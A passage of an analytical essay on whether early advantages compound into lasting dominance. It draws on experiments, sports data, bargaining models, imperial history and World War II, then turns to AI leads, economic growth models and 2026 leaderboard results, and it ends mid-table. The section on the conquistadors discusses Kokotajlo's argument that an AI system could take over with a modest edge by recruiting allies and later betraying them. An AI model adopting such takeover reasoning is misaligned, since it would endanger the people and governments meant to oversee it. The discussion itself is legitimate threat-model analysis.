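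The experiment is better evidence that beliefs matter than that strategic incentives don't. The intervals for the last three versions overlap a lot, so the differences between them could be due to chance. The strategic incentive was also fairly weak. A full round of work cost $3, so, counting only money, the second round was worth at most $13 to the leader and at least $7 to the laggard. In the worked example above, it was worth three times as much to the leader as to the laggard. Ten minutes of typing is also a far smaller burden, relative to what is at stake, than another war.

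In an earlier best-of-three experiment, however, Mago, Sheremeta and Yates (2012) reported that players' efforts, and how often the contest ended after two rounds, were consistent with the strategic pattern. In such experiments, according to Descamps and colleagues, players chose a level of effort and paid for it. This made the cost of continuing more obvious than it was for students typing strings of characters.

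Laggards who give up because they think they are weaker might keep fighting if they knew they had lost the first battle by bad luck. That knowledge will not change the minds of those who give up because the remaining battles would take too much effort. A lucky victory can start a snowball in either case, but secrecy and propaganda matter much more when laggards quit because they think they are weaker.

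Professional sport provides more data, though without random assignment. *Scoring dynamics across professional team sports* (Merritt and Clauset, 2013) analysed 1.28 million scoring events in American football, ice hockey and basketball. In football and hockey, the larger a team's lead, the more likely it was to score next. A team leading by ten points had about a 55% chance of scoring next in college football and 52% in the professional game. In professional basketball, the leading team was less likely to score next, so leads tended to shrink.

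Merritt and Clauset attribute the pattern in football and hockey to differences in skill. Suppose one team has a 60% chance of making each score, whatever has happened before, but spectators don't know which team it is. The team that scores first is probably the better one, so it has a 52% chance of scoring next. A team three scores ahead has a 55% chance. Scoring therefore appears to make further scoring more likely, even though no score affects the next. The pattern was stronger in college football, where teams differ more in skill.

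No mixture of skill levels could produce the shrinking leads in basketball. Merritt and Clauset suggest that coaches rest their best players when the team is ahead and send them back in when it is behind. Football and hockey teams have less freedom to do this. The difference between the sports affects how soon a result becomes predictable. In football, a forecast based on the score was right more than 80% of the time after three scoring events, while in basketball it took more than 40 scoring events to reach that accuracy.

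Sport is a poor guide to how strongly gains compound in war, because the rules prevent the winner of one play from removing the other team's best players. But the study does give a reason to be careful when interpreting a run of victories. A conqueror who wins ten battles in a row may have gained strength from each, or may have been much stronger than everyone else from the start.

### Giving way step by step, or fighting at once

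The rivals in these contests can only fight or stop fighting. States can also make a deal, but the weaker side has to worry that its rival will demand more later, as with the 90-to-10 division of the provinces.

In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) modelled two states that divide a territory. Each year, one state proposes a new division, and the other accepts it or starts a war that eliminates one of them. Both states know their odds of winning, which depend on how much territory each held the year before.

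Suppose the proposing state holds 60% of the territory, and each state's chance of winning a war equals its share. A war would cost each state one year's income from the whole territory. Both care about each year 10% less than the one before, so owning the whole territory forever is worth ten years' income. The other state will then give up 1% of the territory every year, because postponing war by a year is worth a tenth of a year's income, the same as 1% of the territory forever. After about 40 years, the proposing state owns everything without a war.

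Fearon calls these small demands "salami tactics", a phrase he takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling. The weaker state foresees the later demands, so it concedes more slowly. If territory had no effect on military strength, the weaker state would give up 10% at once and nothing after that. But it never finds the next small demand worth fighting a war over.

At m = 1, each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, and the state that makes the proposals gains whatever its size. At m = 2, territory affects the odds more strongly, and a state with 80% of it would win 94% of the time. That state would rather fight than settle for 80%, so its neighbour has to keep conceding until it has almost nothing. At m = 0.5, territory affects the odds less strongly, and the larger state would win only 67% of the time. The smaller state would then rather fight than keep its present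 share, so the larger one concedes territory until they are roughly equal. The feedback threshold is again m = 1, as it was when the two kingdoms fought and the winner took a fixed fraction of the loser's resources.

A weaker state will concede step by step only if each concession does little to weaken it further. Suppose it holds 40% of the territory, including a hill that protects its capital. It has a 25% chance of winning a war now, but would have only a 5% chance without the hill. If it fights now, it can expect a quarter of ten years' income, minus the war's cost of one year's income, which leaves 1.5 years' income. If it gives up the hill, it keeps the rest of its land for a year, worth at most 0.4 years' income. It would then have to accept any demand, because a war would cost it more than it could expect to win, so it fights at once instead of giving up the hill.

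Both states would prefer a permanent 70–30 split to a war. The stronger could expect seven years' income from the split, compared with 6.5 from a war, and the weaker could expect three instead of 1.5. The deal fails because the stronger state cannot commit to stopping once it has the hill. A treaty that kept all troops off the hill might solve the problem, but only if someone could enforce it.

Fearon found that war can also occur when the territory cannot be divided finely and the states care enough about the future. Any concession then changes the odds noticeably. These wars occur when one state is moderately stronger. If the two are nearly equal, neither expects to gain enough from fighting, and if one already holds almost everything, the little that remains isn't worth a war.

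Czechoslovakia in 1938 fits only part of this argument. The border region that Germany demanded at Munich contained the country's main fortifications, so giving it up greatly reduced the chance of resisting later. Czechoslovakia still gave way, and Germany occupied Prague six months later. Britain and France had refused to help defend the border, and the Czechoslovak government may have thought a war hopeless even with the fortifications, in which case it had little to lose by conceding them.

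Small states do sometimes fight when defeat is almost certain, as Finland did against the Soviet Union in 1939. In Fearon's model, a state that weak would rather give up peacefully than suffer the losses of a war. He suggests that some of these states fight to gain a reputation for resisting, while others hope another great power will join them.

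## How often did early gains lead to lasting dominance in history?

A small state that resists a much stronger one often hopes that other states will join it before they are attacked too. Balance-of-power theorists think other states usually do join. In the strongest version of the theory, if one state comes close to dominating the rest, the others ally against it or build up their own strength until they can stop it. This would be a powerful negative feedback, since every conquest would bring the conqueror more enemies.

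The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that states had balanced against dominant powers "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". But most of the evidence came from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Napoleon and Hitler. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collected studies of other places and periods, and found that one power repeatedly came to dominate.

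### Eight cases outside modern Europe

Six of the eight studies cover Assyria and its neighbours (900–600 BCE), the Greek city-states and Persia in the fifth century BCE, India (about 600–232 BCE), ancient China, the Americas (1400–1800) and East Asia (1300–1900). The other two cover the rise of Rome.

Kaufman and colleagues treat a group of states as one system if each has to take the others into account. A state dominates the system if it has political and military control over most of it. It need not annex the other states, as long as it effectively controls their foreign policy. Rome counts as dominant, even though the Parthian Empire and the larger German tribes stayed outside its control. This standard is much weaker than the one in the models of total victory, where one side won every province.

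By contrast, they define balancing strictly, so an alliance counts only if it aims to check the state that might dominate the whole system. A state that joins the strongest power against a local rival is "bandwagoning", even if it feels more threatened by the rival.

Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) argued in a companion article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, that their choice of cases did not matter, because one significant counterexample is enough to refute a universal law. That is right, but we can't estimate how often dominance occurs from eight counterexamples. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the subject and concluded that balance is not the normal condition of international politics, though a weaker version of balance of power theory might survive.

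Even complete dominance did not always last. The Chinese state of Qin conquered its six remaining rivals between 230 and 221 BCE, but its dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later. The Han dynasty then reunited most of the country, so the unified empire outlasted Qin rule.

### Why the others did not combine

Suppose a conqueror has 40 units and three neighbours have 20 each. The odds follow the ratio form at m = 2, and winning a war costs nothing. If the neighbours fight together, the conqueror has a 31% chance of victory. If it fights them one at a time and takes everything each loser had, its chance of beating all three is 80% × 90% × 94%, or about 68%. (At m = 1, its chance is 40% either way, so an alliance helps only when decisiveness is above 1.)

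The neighbours may still fail to unite, because an alliance that stops the conqueror also protects states that stay out of the war. If two neighbours are already fighting together, the third has a 47% chance of eventually being conquered if it waits and a 31% chance if it joins. If the same 60 units belonged to six smaller neighbours, the last one to join would reduce its risk only from 39% to 31%, and might decide that this was not worth a war.

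Kaufman and colleagues describe how conquerors could exploit this problem, for example by offering one state a share of the spoils for standing aside or by bribing officials in another. States far from the danger had another reason to leave the fighting to others. Qi, the Chinese kingdom farthest from Qin, stayed out of the final wars until Qin had conquered the other five kingdoms.

States also found it hard to know whom to balance against. Around 200 BCE, several Greek states asked Rome to help them against Macedon. Rome defeated Macedon and within a few decades dominated the Greeks as well. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* examines three ancient and medieval systems, each with three great powers, including the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BCE. The two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest, but when one power suddenly declined, the other two had a strong incentive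 to race each other for the spoils.

States can also balance against a leader by copying its weapons and methods. In the past these have usually spread to followers, though AI may be an exception. But copying often required reforms at home that threatened powerful people, who then blocked the reforms.

According to Wohlforth and colleagues, one state was likely to dominate when it could govern what it conquered and no new great power entered from outside. The second condition helps explain why Europe was different, since Russia and the United States, on the edge of the European system, joined in against states that might otherwise have dominated its centre.

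### Does conquest pay?

A conqueror can gain from its neighbours' disunity even if the land it takes is worthless. The table uses the same three neighbours, fought one at a time at m = 2, and varies how much each conquest adds to the conqueror's strength.

| Net gain from each conquest | Chance of conquering all three |
|---|---|
| 20 units (everything the loser had) | 68% |
| 10 units | 62% |
| Nothing | 51% |
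| A loss of 5 units, because garrisons cost more than the land yields | 42% |

Even in the last row, the conqueror does better than its 31% chance against a united alliance. But it would struggle to hold its conquests, because its garrisons would keep costing more than the land brought in.

In farming societies, wealth came largely from land, so conquest could add directly to a state's power. Kaufman and colleagues describe a dispute over whether conquest still does so in modern economies. Valerie Bunce and Stephen Brooks argue that conquests now cost more to keep than they bring in, while Peter Liberman argues that they can still be profitable.

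Liberman's main evidence comes from occupied industrial societies, especially western Europe under Nazi Germany. Germany charged France 20 million Reichsmarks a day for the cost of the occupation. By August 1944, more than 7 million foreign civilians and prisoners of war were working in Germany, most of them under compulsion. Liberman argues that a ruthless occupier can get this compliance because people in an industrial society depend on wages and food that the occupier controls, and few will risk their lives to resist.

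Bunce thought the Soviet bloc in eastern Europe had changed from an asset into a liability for Moscow. Brooks argues that modern production depends on skilled workers and on suppliers in many countries. An invader can seize a factory and still lose the designs, parts and customers that made it profitable.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different lengths of time. An occupier at war can strip a country of machinery, food and workers for a few years without caring what is left, and that may be enough to help it win the next campaign. To profit for decades, it has to let people invest and keep them willing to work, which is much harder. Liberman's wartime evidence is therefore better support for the claim that conquests help a state make further conquests than for the claim that an empire can profit from them permanently.

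### The Axis powers from 1939 to 1945

Germany won its early victories against opponents who had failed to unite against it. In August 1939 the Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany, which left Britain and France to fight Germany without Soviet help. When France fell in June 1940, Germany no longer had a western front on land, and a year later it could turn most of its army against the Soviet Union. By then it was also drawing money, goods and labour from much of the continent.

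Japan made similar gains in the months after December 1941, when it seized Malaya, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. It had gone to war partly for the oil of the East Indies, but that oil had to be shipped thousands of kilometres to Japan. American submarines sank so many tankers that the captured wells were of little use by the end of the war.

Germany and Japan's expansion also created the coalition that defeated them. Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941. In December, Japan attacked the United States, and Germany then declared war on the United States as well. Within six months, the Axis had made enemies of the two largest powers outside the war. In 1944 the United States built about 96,000 military aircraft, and the Soviet Union and Britain built about 67,000 more. Together, the three Allies built more than twice as many as Germany and Japan, which built about 68,000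 combined.

The Axis could do little to reduce Allied production. American factories were out of range, and the Soviet Union had moved much of its threatened industry east. In Bellany's model of reinforcement, a side can break a stalemate by damaging its enemy's supplies. Allied bombers and submarines could reach Axis supplies, but Germany and Japan could not do enough damage to Allied ones.

Germany's conquests made it stronger in absolute terms, but the coalition against it gained strength faster, so Germany's share of power fell and it lost the war. This reversal may not have been inevitable, because the coalition's members had to survive long enough to use their larger resources. If the Soviet Union had collapsed in 1941, Germany might have secured most of Europe before the United States had built its army.

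### Do empires follow a common curve?

Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, fitted one equation to the territory of fourteen empires. Four were maritime, six were land empires, and four expanded mainly through modern war: Napoleonic France, the Italian Empire, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan. The equation is

dx/dt = rx(1 − e^(αt))

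where x is the empire's territory and t is the time in years, counted from the peak. Long before the peak, e^(αt) is close to zero, so territory grows at the rate r. The term then grows at the rate α and reaches one at the peak, where expansion stops. After that, territory shrinks faster and faster. (The Gompertz law, which the solution generalises, comes from the study of ageing.)

Roman and colleagues interpret the growing term as the burden of governing and defending an empire, which they call the "chronophage", or time-eater. For Britain, α is about 7% a year. They compare this with the growth of the Colonial Service, from about 1,000 officials in 1900 to nearly 18,000 in 1954, or roughly 5–7% a year.

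Their fitted parameters imply these times for each empire to grow from half its peak size to its peak, and then to shrink back to half.

| Empire | Fitted peak | α per year | Years from half to peak | Years from peak to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mongol | 1292 | 0.004 | 58 | 54 |
| British | 1923 | 0.07 | 67 | 27 |
| Napoleonic France | 1811 | 0.70 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| Italian | 1935 | 0.43 | 26 | 6.2 |
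| Nazi Germany | 1942 | 0.03 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Imperial Japan | 1944 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 0.5 |

Roman and colleagues find that wartime expansions peak near their end and then contract quickly. The table shows the same pattern, although Germany's curve is almost symmetrical. A late peak also shows that territory is a poor guide to who is winning. Japan's territory peaked two years after it lost four aircraft carriers at Midway and, with them, much of its ability to attack at sea.

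The close fits are much weaker evidence that empires collapse because of their own growth. The burden in the equation depends only on time, so an empire that stopped expanding would face the same burden as one that doubled in size. The model therefore contains no negative feedback from growth. The fit also cannot separate the effects of administrative costs from those of foreign armies, and Roman and colleagues accept that the wartime empires provoked coalitions against themselves.

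The German parameters are particularly hard to interpret. The fitted r is 15.9 per year. Taken literally, this means that Germany's territory, growing at its early rate, would have increased by a factor of about eight million in a year. The curve matches the data because r and α together give it the right width, so neither can be interpreted well by itself.

We also can't use this model to test whether dominance can last, because every curve with a positive α must eventually fall towards zero. Roman and colleagues leave out Rome and the Ottoman Empire, partly because these empires adapted their institutions as they grew and stayed near their greatest size for long periods. They also smooth out some sudden losses, such as Portugal's loss of 90% of its territory between 1820 and 1822. Smoothing is reasonable for studying long-run trends, but it removes the evidence most useful for deciding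 whether empires shrink gradually or break up all at once.

### Can a small force start the snowball?

Unlike Japan and Germany, which were already great powers when they began to expand, the Spanish conquerors of Mexico and Peru started with a few hundred men. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo uses their example to challenge a simple model in which nobody can take over the world without first having more power than everyone else combined.

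*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes three historical examples. Hernán Cortés allied with the city of Tlaxcala, which already wanted to rebel against the Aztecs, and launched a wider uprising. By the final assault on the Aztec capital in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The Spanish later betrayed their allies and took control of the whole region. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor and later conquered the empire. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, although his enemies had fairly similar weapons.

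Kokotajlo thinks that better technology only partly explains the Spanish and Portuguese conquests. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors and left, they probably would not have conquered Mexico. The invaders also had experience of conquest, which helped them choose allies and judge when they could break a promise. He infers that an AI system might take over with only a moderate advantage in technology and strategy.

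Critics replied that disease explained much of the conquerors' success. Smallpox killed huge numbers of Aztecs during the war, including many of their leaders. Kokotajlo answered that disease did not help Afonso, and that even if it had cut the Aztecs' power by 90%, the Spanish would still have been vastly outnumbered. But an army that loses most of its commanders may lose a larger share of its strength than of its soldiers. Disease probably also helped Pizarro before he arrived, by killing an Inca emperor whose sons then fought a civil war over the succession. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might require "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the concession after reading more history.

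The Spaniards made up about 1% of the army that attacked the Aztec capital, and local allies made up the rest. The two sides' total numbers were comparable, so the battle itself is consistent with the simple model. The bigger difficulty is explaining how 1,000 Spaniards came to control an alliance of that size and kept control after victory. Part of the answer is that the Aztecs' subjects saw their rulers as the main threat, as the Greeks had seen Macedon. Early success could then bring in more supporters, as in the revolt model with shifting loyalties.

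Kokotajlo's cases are all successes. He argues that three such conquests from one small region in one period can't be a coincidence, and that these conquerors had few failures. But the cases are not independent, since Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and some attempts did fail. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, of whom only four reached Mexico. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513. The successes show that a small force can sometimes set off a snowball, but we would need a list of all the attempts to estimate how often it works.

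### What depends on slow transport and human armies

Distance protected many of the states that escaped conquest. The political scientist Robert Gilpin used the term "loss-of-strength gradient" for the way a state's power weakens far from home. Technology can change how much distance matters. The Aegean was a barrier to Persia, but Rome used the whole Mediterranean as a supply route. Today, missiles and cyberattacks can cross an ocean in minutes. A country in the position of the United States in 1941 could no longer count on building up its forces out of reach, although an invader would still have to move troops and supplies by ship, aircraft or road.

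Slow communication made it easier for conquerors to repeat a successful tactic. Pizarro knew how Cortés had conquered Mexico, while the Incas did not. Today, other governments would hear of an open attack within hours, so an attacker would have less of this advantage unless it could keep its early moves secret.

Much of the difficulty of running an empire came from depending on people. Conquerors had to pay soldiers and officials, guard against desertion and get work out of populations that hated them. Machines that could fight, govern and run captured factories would reduce these problems and make a captured province easier to put to use, more like a captured tank. Conquests have also often stalled or collapsed when garrisons refused to fight or changed sides, which machines would prevent. But an army of machines would need electricity, spare parts and secure software, and an enemy who found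 a flaw in the software might disable much of the army at once.

The difficulty of forming a coalition depends much less on technology. Governments would still disagree about who was most dangerous, and each would still prefer to leave the resisting to others. After Qin's first conquest, Qi had nine years to change its mind about resisting before Qin conquered it too. In a faster conflict, a government that waited to see who was winning might have only days.

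## Can a lead in AI grow into dominance without fighting?

Qin, Rome and Spain had to fight for their gains, and each war gave other states a reason to resist. A country or company that led in AI might not need to attack anyone. If its lead kept growing, everyone else's share of world output could shrink towards zero even as they stayed at peace and grew richer.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes the "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect AI systems to take over most AI research. The quality of a company's existing systems would then determine how fast it progressed, so even a small lead would grow until nobody could catch up. The paper quotes a pitch deck in which the AI company Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025–26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

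### Leads in ideas and leads in time

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could get decisively ahead even if AI progress were gradual and spread among many projects. He assumed a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In the industrial era, he thought, a great power 30 years ahead of the others could have conquered the world. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At the faster speed, a lead of four months to three years would give the same advantage. He put the chance that some project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

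In Kokotajlo's model, the leading project can extend its lead even if the rest of the world combined makes more discoveries. Each project chooses which of its discoveries to publish, and everyone can use the published ones. The leader also has a large stock of secret discoveries, so it works slightly faster than any rival and its stock grows. Kokotajlo expected secrets to leak only a little faster than they do now, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same. Even with spies inside the American atomic bomb project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

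He later found a mistake in this argument, and explained it with two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. Suppose each car speeds up by 3 metres per second every second. When the second car sets off, the first is 13.5 metres ahead, and seven seconds later it is 76.5 metres ahead. The gap keeps growing, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. If two AI projects keep all their discoveries secret, the leader gets further ahead in ideas in the same way, but its lead in time stays fixed.

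When most progress is shared, the leader's lead in time shrinks. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and the follower gains 100 new ideas a year, so the follower is a year behind. Public research then speeds up tenfold, and the leader's secret stock grows to 150 ideas. The follower can now gain that many in about eight weeks. Kokotajlo compared public research to a strong wind that pushes two cars equally.

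Faster progress helps the leader much less than Kokotajlo had thought. If progress is ten times faster, a leader needs only a tenth as much lead time to dominate, but when most progress is shared, its actual lead may also shrink to about a tenth. He still believed that a lead of several months could be decisive if a project kept it, and that a single company doing 30% of the important research at the start could probably get that far ahead.

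### How the largest economy could outgrow the rest

A lead that stays fixed in time can still bring dominance if growth keeps accelerating. Tom Davidson applied this idea to whole economies in the Forethought paper on whether one country could outgrow the world. In recent history, output has doubled roughly every 30 years, and countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative sizes. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output and buy still more labour. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew. (Davidson notes that most economists do not expect a large acceleration.) His equation for such an economy is

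Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is output at the start, t is time and k sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment equals k times output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. Taken literally, output becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(kY0), so the equation can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth down.

To find out how a lead develops, we can take the reciprocal of both sides of the equation, which gives 1/Y = 1/Y0 − kt. The value of 1/Y falls at the same rate in both countries, so the difference between their values stays constant. If the leader starts with 51 units of output and the follower with 49, the difference is 1/49 − 1/51, or about 0.0008. When the leader has 99 times the follower's output, the difference equals 98 divided by the leader's output, so the leader must be producing about 122,000 units, 2,400 times its starting output.

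The last column of the table assumes that the leader's economy starts out growing at 3% a year.

| Starting split | Leader's growth by the time it is 90 to 10 | Leader's growth by the time it is 99 to 1 | Follower's growth by the time it is 99 to 1 | Follower's lag in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 196-fold | 2,400-fold | 25-fold | 16 months |
| 60 to 40 | 16-fold | 196-fold | 3-fold | 17 years |
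| 70 to 30 | 6-fold | 74-fold | 1.7-fold | 44 years |

In the first row, the follower becomes 25 times richer while its share falls from 49% to 1%. It reaches every level of output 16 months after the leader, just as the second car stays three seconds behind. But near the end, the leader multiplies its output by 99 in those 16 months.

The same reasoning works for any two economies that follow the same path at different times. The leader's output divided by the follower's equals the factor by which the leader has grown during its lead. To be 99 times larger, the leader has to double its output between six and seven times during its lead. With a lead of a year, it would have to double about every eight weeks, and with a lead of three weeks, about every three days.

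Davidson estimates that soon after AI reached human level, physical capital, such as factories and robots, would take about a year to double. At that pace, a six-month lead would make the leader's economy only 1.4 times as large as the follower's. He thinks the doubling time could eventually fall to weeks, and a lead that was still six months long would then be enormous. But if the lead shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, the leader stays the same number of doublings ahead, and its relative advantage doesn't grow.

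### Why half of world output matters

Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy than like the separate ones assumed so far. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other three-quarters formed one trading bloc, the bloc would grow faster and the United States would fall behind. Forethought therefore sets its threshold at half of world output. A country above that threshold can stop trading with the others without falling behind, so it can demand favourable terms for continuing to trade.

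The threshold is that high only if the others act as one bloc. A country with 40% could outgrow two rivals with 30% each if those two didn't trade with each other. The same kind of disunity among rivals helped Qin.

Davidson thinks the leading AI country could plausibly produce more than 50% of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. A 25% share cannot rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would give a share of 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

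However, no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on specialised steps in many countries, including machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson considers a case in which trade ends suddenly and every country's output falls by two-thirds. In his equation, growth rates also fall by two-thirds, so the larger side still wins but takes three times as long. A leading country might accept that delay, or avoid the shock by separating its economy from the others gradually.

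This answer works only if both sides lose about the same fraction of their output. If a leader with 60 units lost two-thirds and the others, with 40, lost a quarter, the leader would have 20 units to their 30 and fall below the threshold. A country whose AI companies rely on foreign chips and chip-making machines could easily lose the larger fraction.

Davidson also considers whether fear of setting a precedent could stop a bloc from forming. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that if the bloc is a single country, its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away. The second reply is weaker for an alliance,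 whose members have no common government to hold them to the agreement.

A country with 90% of world output might not keep that share, because others could catch up once it reached the limits of technology and stopped growing. It could prevent this by claiming most of the solar system's resources while it was still ahead, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If each country could claim resources only in proportion to its current output, expansion into space would preserve the leader's dominance but would not create it.

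### Can the others copy fast enough?

Davidson finds the most convincing objection to be that those who are behind can copy the leader. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century by adopting technology that others had developed. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model with training techniques from American companies. Competitors can also buy access to an AI system and train another model on its answers, or buy a robot and take it apart to learn how it works.

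Copying is most effective while the lead is small. At 51 to 49, if the leader grows at 3% a year, the follower grows at 2.88% under the equation, so copying needs to add only 0.12 percentage points for the follower to match the leader's growth rate. At 70 to 30, it would have to add 1.7 points.

The leader's own companies would also help spread its technology. AI can design robots, but building them takes factories, materials and workers, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson describes American AI systems directing German workers in German factories, while AI companies compete for the business by offering ever better terms. The resulting robots would be in Germany, along with the machines that build the next generation. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban some of its companies' most profitable sales. Davidson thinks it might do so as part of an alliance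 against authoritarian countries, by extending existing controls on chip exports. He thinks it might also do so if a small group had seized power and wanted to dominate the world.

Kokotajlo replied to Davidson that copying would be too slow to matter. Engineers work at human speed when they reverse-engineer a new product. If the leader's AI systems were making progress 100 times faster, its six-month lead would equal 50 years of progress at human speed, and any copy would be out of date before it reached the market. The leader could also keep secrets more easily, because its researchers would be AI systems and rivals could no longer place a human spy among them.

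Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too. Systems that make it 100 times faster to design a product should also make it much faster to copy one. But he accepted that if AI were improving extremely quickly, a country whose systems were six months behind might not be able to keep up.

They still disagreed about how fast factories and robots could multiply. Davidson thinks rapid improvement in AI software may end years before the physical expansion does. The followers would then have AI almost as good as the leader's and plenty of time to build. Kokotajlo expects the two to overlap, so that the leader controls more than half of the world's useful physical capital before its rivals' AI catches up. A small country that started with 5% of the world's capital would need slightly more than four doublings to match everyone else, even if the rest stood still. With a six-month lead, it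 would have to double its capital about every six weeks.

A single company would have an even harder task. Davidson supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before rivals match its AI. If its capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion by then, more than the roughly $400 trillion held by the rest of the world. If its capital doubled once a year, it would reach only $1.7 trillion. Firms like ASML could also demand a large share of the profits, or wait a few months and work with the second-best AI company.

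This debate assumes that the leader can keep its technology to itself and that nobody interferes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt both assumptions in *Against racing to AGI*. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as capable as the best people in every cognitive field. They argue that dominance probably depends on the size of the lead rather than on being first to reach a particular level. For example, AI at level 30 might overwhelm a rival with AI at level 15 but not one with AI at level 29.

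Rivals have ways to keep the gap small. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level cybersecurity scale on which only the highest level would stop the best-resourced states from stealing a model, and they put AI companies at level two or three. But a theft closes the gap only briefly, and the thief still needs the chips and skilled staff to run and improve the model. States that feared being left behind could also sabotage or bomb data centres, and the leader's rise would then no longer be peaceful. If AI began to improve itself very rapidly, its owners might lose control of it, and then no country would have the advantage.

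Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is not in a country's interest, and illustrate this with payoffs. On the view they oppose, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does, so racing is better whatever the rival does. They lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because they consider dominance less likely, and the payoff for a two-sided race to 1, because of its dangers. Racing then gains a country nothing if its rival holds back, but still gets it 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Since racing is never the worse choice with these numbers, their conclusion depends on a separate claim, that one country's decision to race makes its rivals more likely to race too.

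### How long did AI leads last in 2026?

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index. First place in the index passed from one company to another twice in three weeks in late 2026. In April, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had shared first place, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026). Anthropic led on 1 September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026), and again on 27 October. The next day, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google one point ahead. By 17 November, Anthropic was back in first place and OpenAI had moved up to second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

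Google's recovery is stronger evidence against compounding than these changes at the top, some of which came down to a point or two. The Google model that shared first place in April scored 30 on the harder version of the index in use at the end of September. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found that Google's new model scored 53, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google had fallen far behind and caught up within six months. This doesn't refute the prediction in Anthropic's pitch deck, which concerned the models after those of 2025–26, but so far there is little sign of it coming true.

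Separate companies have also had nearly identical results. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning questions of HLE-Diamond, a difficult exam in the index. Models from five companies each came first in at least one of the nine evaluations. The leader can also depend on who is measuring. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law. It ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first in late November, when Anthropic led the Intelligence Index.

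Open-weight models trail by more. Their developers publish the trained model for anyone to run, which is the most complete form of diffusion. On 27 October, the best ones available to download scored 32, against 58 for the leader. Another, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, but its developer had not yet released it. Artificial Analysis reported a 12-point gap between the leader and Kimi, compared with a 3-point gap between the leader and the best open-weight model on the previous version of the index. This isn't good evidence that the leader is pulling away, because Artificial Analysis had just replaced several of the tests and moved more of the index to private questions, which are harder to prepare for.

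The best downloadable models scored 32 points on the index in October, close to the 30 points that Google's April model scored in September. This suggests that in October anyone could download a model about as good as the best one from six months earlier, though the comparison is rough because the scores come from different versions of the index.

These short leads are good evidence that several companies can currently reach the same level within weeks or months of one another. They are weaker evidence of what a company could achieve if it stopped selling its best models. Kokotajlo's scenario begins with the leading companies becoming secretive. A public index can't measure a model that nobody outside the company has tested, so the rankings could stay close while the real gap widened.

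A lead that is trivial now could matter a great deal if growth became much faster. A three-week lead would make the leader's economy about 4% larger than the follower's if output doubled every year, but eight times as large if output doubled every week. Counting how often first place changes hands is therefore a poor way to detect compounding. A more worrying sign would be a lead that stayed the same length in months while AI progress sped up.

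## What makes a temporary AI lead permanent in a formal growth model?

A lead in AI might also grow because running AI on a large scale gives the leader experience and money that its rivals lack. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, combines several such feedback loops in one model. The model shows when a head start of a few months fades and when it keeps growing.

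Sytsma says a leader has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself so strongly that the follower cannot restore the balance in time to matter. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, this concerns income rather than world domination. It is also not strictly permanent, since Sytsma accepts that a large shock or an early enough response could still end it.

### Four gaps between leader and follower

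The model has two blocs, each a country or a group of countries. In the model, AI can do any work that people can, and four gaps separate the leader from the follower.

| Gap | What it compares | What widens it |
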